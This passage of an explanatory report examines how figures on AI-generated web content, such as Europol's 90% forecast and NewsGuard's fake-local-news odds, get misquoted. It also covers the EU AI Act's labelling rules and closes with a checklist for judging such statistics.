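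She didn't name her experts in either place. The number may have come from Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video, which she praised in the interview just before giving the number. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalled predicting in 2020 that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He added that it was hard to measure where things stood. If he was one of the experts, the forecast began as a guess by someone with a product to sell, but these sources don't prove the link.

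Later writers changed Europol's claim further. Harrison's *Experts* quoted the sentence accurately, but under a headline that changed "may be" to "will be". A market-research note, Sevilla's *Navigating the AI content boom* (2023), called the claim "a study by Europol", although Europol hadn't studied the question. *Vi kan rett og slett ikke vite hva som er ekte*, from the Norwegian science site forskning.no, attributed to Europol a figure of 95% of all new content. In September 2026, an article from an Australian university, UTS (2026), still listed Europol's report among its references. Two years earlier, Norwegian fact-checkers had rated the claim "not verifiable" in Faktisk.no's *Utdatert estimat om framtidig KI-generert innhold* (2024) and called it outdated in the headline.

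The measurements for text are well below 90%. The corrected estimate for crawlable pages in August 2026 is 23.6%. At the recent pace of 8.1 percentage points a year, that share wouldn't reach 90% until late 2034. Graphite found that about half of new English articles were mostly AI-written. The highest figure for new pages is Ahrefs' 74.2%, which counts pages with any AI text at all.

These figures don't test Schick's forecast, because they leave out video and because in her interview she gave it until the end of the decade to come true. Nobody has a comparable count of all online video, and it isn't obvious whether such a count should use files, minutes or views. Europol's definition adds another difficulty because it includes media "manipulated" with AI. Phone cameras routinely use machine learning to sharpen and brighten pictures, so most new photographs might already qualify under a loose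 enough reading. A forecast whose truth depends on such choices is a poor basis for a law or a budget.

Some recent figures are being repeated without their caveats in the same way. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) states in its headline that one in three new web pages "weren't generated by a human", but the article's web address refers only to pages that show signs of AI generation. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot edited can also show such signs. The fraction is close to Pew's 35%, which is the share of pages flagged among the minority of newer pages that carry a date.

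### The odds that a local news site is fake

In June 2024, NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) put the odds at "better than 50-50" that a website claiming to cover local news was fake. NewsGuard had counted 1,265 "pink slime" sites in the United States, meaning sites that pose as neutral local news but have ties to partisan groups or hostile governments. It compared them with the country's 1,213 remaining daily newspapers. The fake sites' share of the two lists together is

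1,265 / (1,265 + 1,213) = 51%

The first problem is that the denominator of 1,213 leaves out weekly newspapers, television and radio stations, and online-only outlets, which also provide local news. The newspaper directory that Russell and colleagues used for their audit had 6,175 entries. Using that number instead lowers the share from 51% to 17%, even without counting broadcasters.

The two counts also have different dates. Northwestern University last updated its newspaper count in December 2023, according to a NewsGuard note reproduced by beSpacific. Newspapers had probably continued to close since then, which would favour NewsGuard's claim. But pink slime sites outnumbered daily newspapers by only 52. NewsGuard said they had moved ahead when it found a pro-Russian network of 167 sites, 64 of which posed as local outlets. Without those 64, the pink slime total would have been 1,201, fewer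 than the number of daily newspapers.

Even complete lists compiled at the same time wouldn't show how likely a reader is to land on a fake site, because people don't pick websites at random. If the average daily newspaper's site got 100 times as many visits as the average pink slime site, only about 1% of visits across the two lists would go to pink slime sites. The real ratio is unknown and must vary a lot from place to place. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reported that many of the pink slime sites targeted swing states, so a voter in Michigan was probably more likely to land on one than a voter in Wyoming.

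The 1,265 "fake" sites are not a count of AI content farms, although the Russian network did use AI. NewsGuard's examples include networks on both the left and the right that it lists because of who runs or pays for them. Such a site can employ real reporters and publish accurate stories.

Five months later, NewsGuard repeated the odds next to a different number. O'Connor gave the total of AI-generated sites as 1,121, cited the decline of local news "worldwide", and concluded that a local news site was more likely than not to be fake. But the 1,121 sites were in many countries, and many sites didn't claim to be local, so the conclusion no longer had even its original numerical basis.

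### What official bodies repeated

The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal agency behind Voice of America, reported NewsGuard's comparison within days. USAGM's *In US, fake news websites now outnumber real local media sites* (2024) compared the fake sites with "legitimate local news websites" and did not mention daily newspapers in that sentence. Axios had already published the comparison with the word "daily" and a warning that the newspaper figure was a year old.

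Europol repeated Schick's forecast, and its version had more influence because people treated the citation as the police agency's own finding. An official body gives a number authority by citing it, whether or not anyone there has checked it.

The French Senate report by Lafon and colleagues relied on a better kind of source, Science Feedback's figures for the share of videos that are AI-generated. These figures are still easy to misquote. The 24% figure for TikTok covers only misinformation videos, so a minister who said that a quarter of all TikTok videos are AI-generated would be citing a share that nobody had measured.

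The web-wide estimates from Pew and from Visokay and colleagues only appeared in the second half of 2026, so official bodies have had little time to use them. The EU has introduced a disclosure duty that applies regardless of how common AI text is, but regulators will still need measurements to find out whether publishers obey it.

### Labels under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The exception, which Pinsent Masons quotes from the Act, covers text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

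Two documents explain how to comply. The first is a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission announced in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. The second is a set of guidelines from 20 July, in which the European Commission (2026) deals separately with the meaning of public-interest text and the editorial exception. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines aren't binding but should shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

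AI systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December 2026, which has now expired (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), it applied to AI developers' separate duty to mark their systems' output, so it didn't postpone a publisher's duty to label articles.

The editorial exception largely determines what regulators have to measure, because a count of labels alone can't show whether publishers are complying. Suppose an authority somehow knows that AI wrote 1,000 of the public-interest articles in a sample and that 100 of them carry a label, so 90% are undisclosed. If editors properly reviewed 600 of the 900 unlabelled articles and their publishers take responsibility for them, only 300 break the rule. If all 900 meet both conditions, none do.

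Existing data fall well short of what policymakers need. Russell and colleagues couldn't see what editors had done with the 193 flagged newspaper articles that carried no disclosure, so some or all of them might have been exempt from disclosure under European rules.

A usable measure of compliance would take several steps:

1. Sample public-interest articles in each country's own languages, including articles from sites that no press directory lists.
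2. Run a detector whose error rates somebody has measured on news in those languages.
3. Open each flagged article as a reader would and look for a label.
4. Ask the publishers of unlabelled articles for evidence of review, such as editing records, and for the name of whoever is responsible.
5. Repeat the exercise every year with the same rules, and rerun any new detector on the old sample.

The second step is hard because detectors miss much more AI text in other languages than in English. Outside researchers can request the fourth, but regulators are in a better position to demand it. Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, with the European Commission's AI Office responsible for the systems it supervises. These regulators will also have to decide how much review is enough. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers, commenting on the draft guidelines, warned that having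 a person merely "check" the text would not qualify. That should rule out a farm that lists an invented editor, but an authority would have to investigate the farm to prove it.

Measuring labels is at least feasible. Science Feedback found a visible label on 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified on the platforms, but that figure covers images and video, which the platforms themselves can label. On an independent website, the operator decides whether to label anything. In Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026), experts warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

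Even full compliance would affect only some farms, because many of TAG's slop domains cover recipes and hairstyles, which would probably not count as matters of public interest.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

Any official who cites NewsGuard's count will hear that the company is politically biased. This criticism comes mostly from American conservatives and is about NewsGuard's main product, a reliability score out of 100 for each news outlet. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, written for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) reported that NewsGuard scored China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as the conservative channel Newsmax. He also pointed out that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill had suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. The scores matter because NewsGuard sells them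 to advertisers and, since 2023, to AI companies.

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard during an inquiry into advertising boycotts. It also approved the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that restrict them from steering clients' money according to political views or certain outside ratings of news outlets. NewsGuard sued the agency in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for constitutionally protected speech. The company describes its criteria as "apolitical and transparent" and says it gives low ratings to partisan local news networks on both sides.

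The count of AI content farms could be accurate even if the scores were unfair. Analysts score an outlet by judging its journalism, but they list a site as a farm by applying the criteria for AI content farms, which a site about celebrity diets can meet without expressing any political opinion.

Political bias could affect the count if analysts were quicker to list sites whose politics they disliked, but the effect on the total would be limited. The most obviously political group on the March 2026 list is the 358 sites tied to the Russian operation Storm-1516, and removing them all would leave 2,648 sites. The farms NewsGuard hasn't found are a much bigger source of error, and a politically neutral tracker would miss them too.

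The pink slime count is more open to this criticism because analysts have to decide which funders make a local news site partisan and when the site's disclosure is good enough. Fair-minded people could disagree about many of the 1,265 sites.

Critics and regulators could test the farm count directly. Sadeghi and colleagues offer the full list of domains to researchers and government agencies on request. A reviewer could draw 200 sites at random, have people with different politics apply the four criteria separately, and publish how often they rejected a listing. If they rejected many more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones, that would be evidence of bias in the list. An official who needs a figure before such a review can reasonably cite 3,006 as the number of sites NewsGuard has identified, without taking a position on its scores.

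### Questions to ask of a new figure

1. Did somebody measure it, or is it a forecast? If it cites another document, does the original use the same words?
2. What does it count: sites, pages, articles, visitors or money?
3. It is a share of what, and which languages, short pages or blocked sites did the researchers leave out?
4. Does it cover everything online on one date or only what was new?
5. Does a page count if a person wrote it and a chatbot edited it?
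6. Which version of which detector did they use, and how often was it wrong on this kind of text?
7. If the figure is said to have grown, did the definition, the sample and the detector stay the same?
8. Would the decision change if the true figure were half as large or twice as large?
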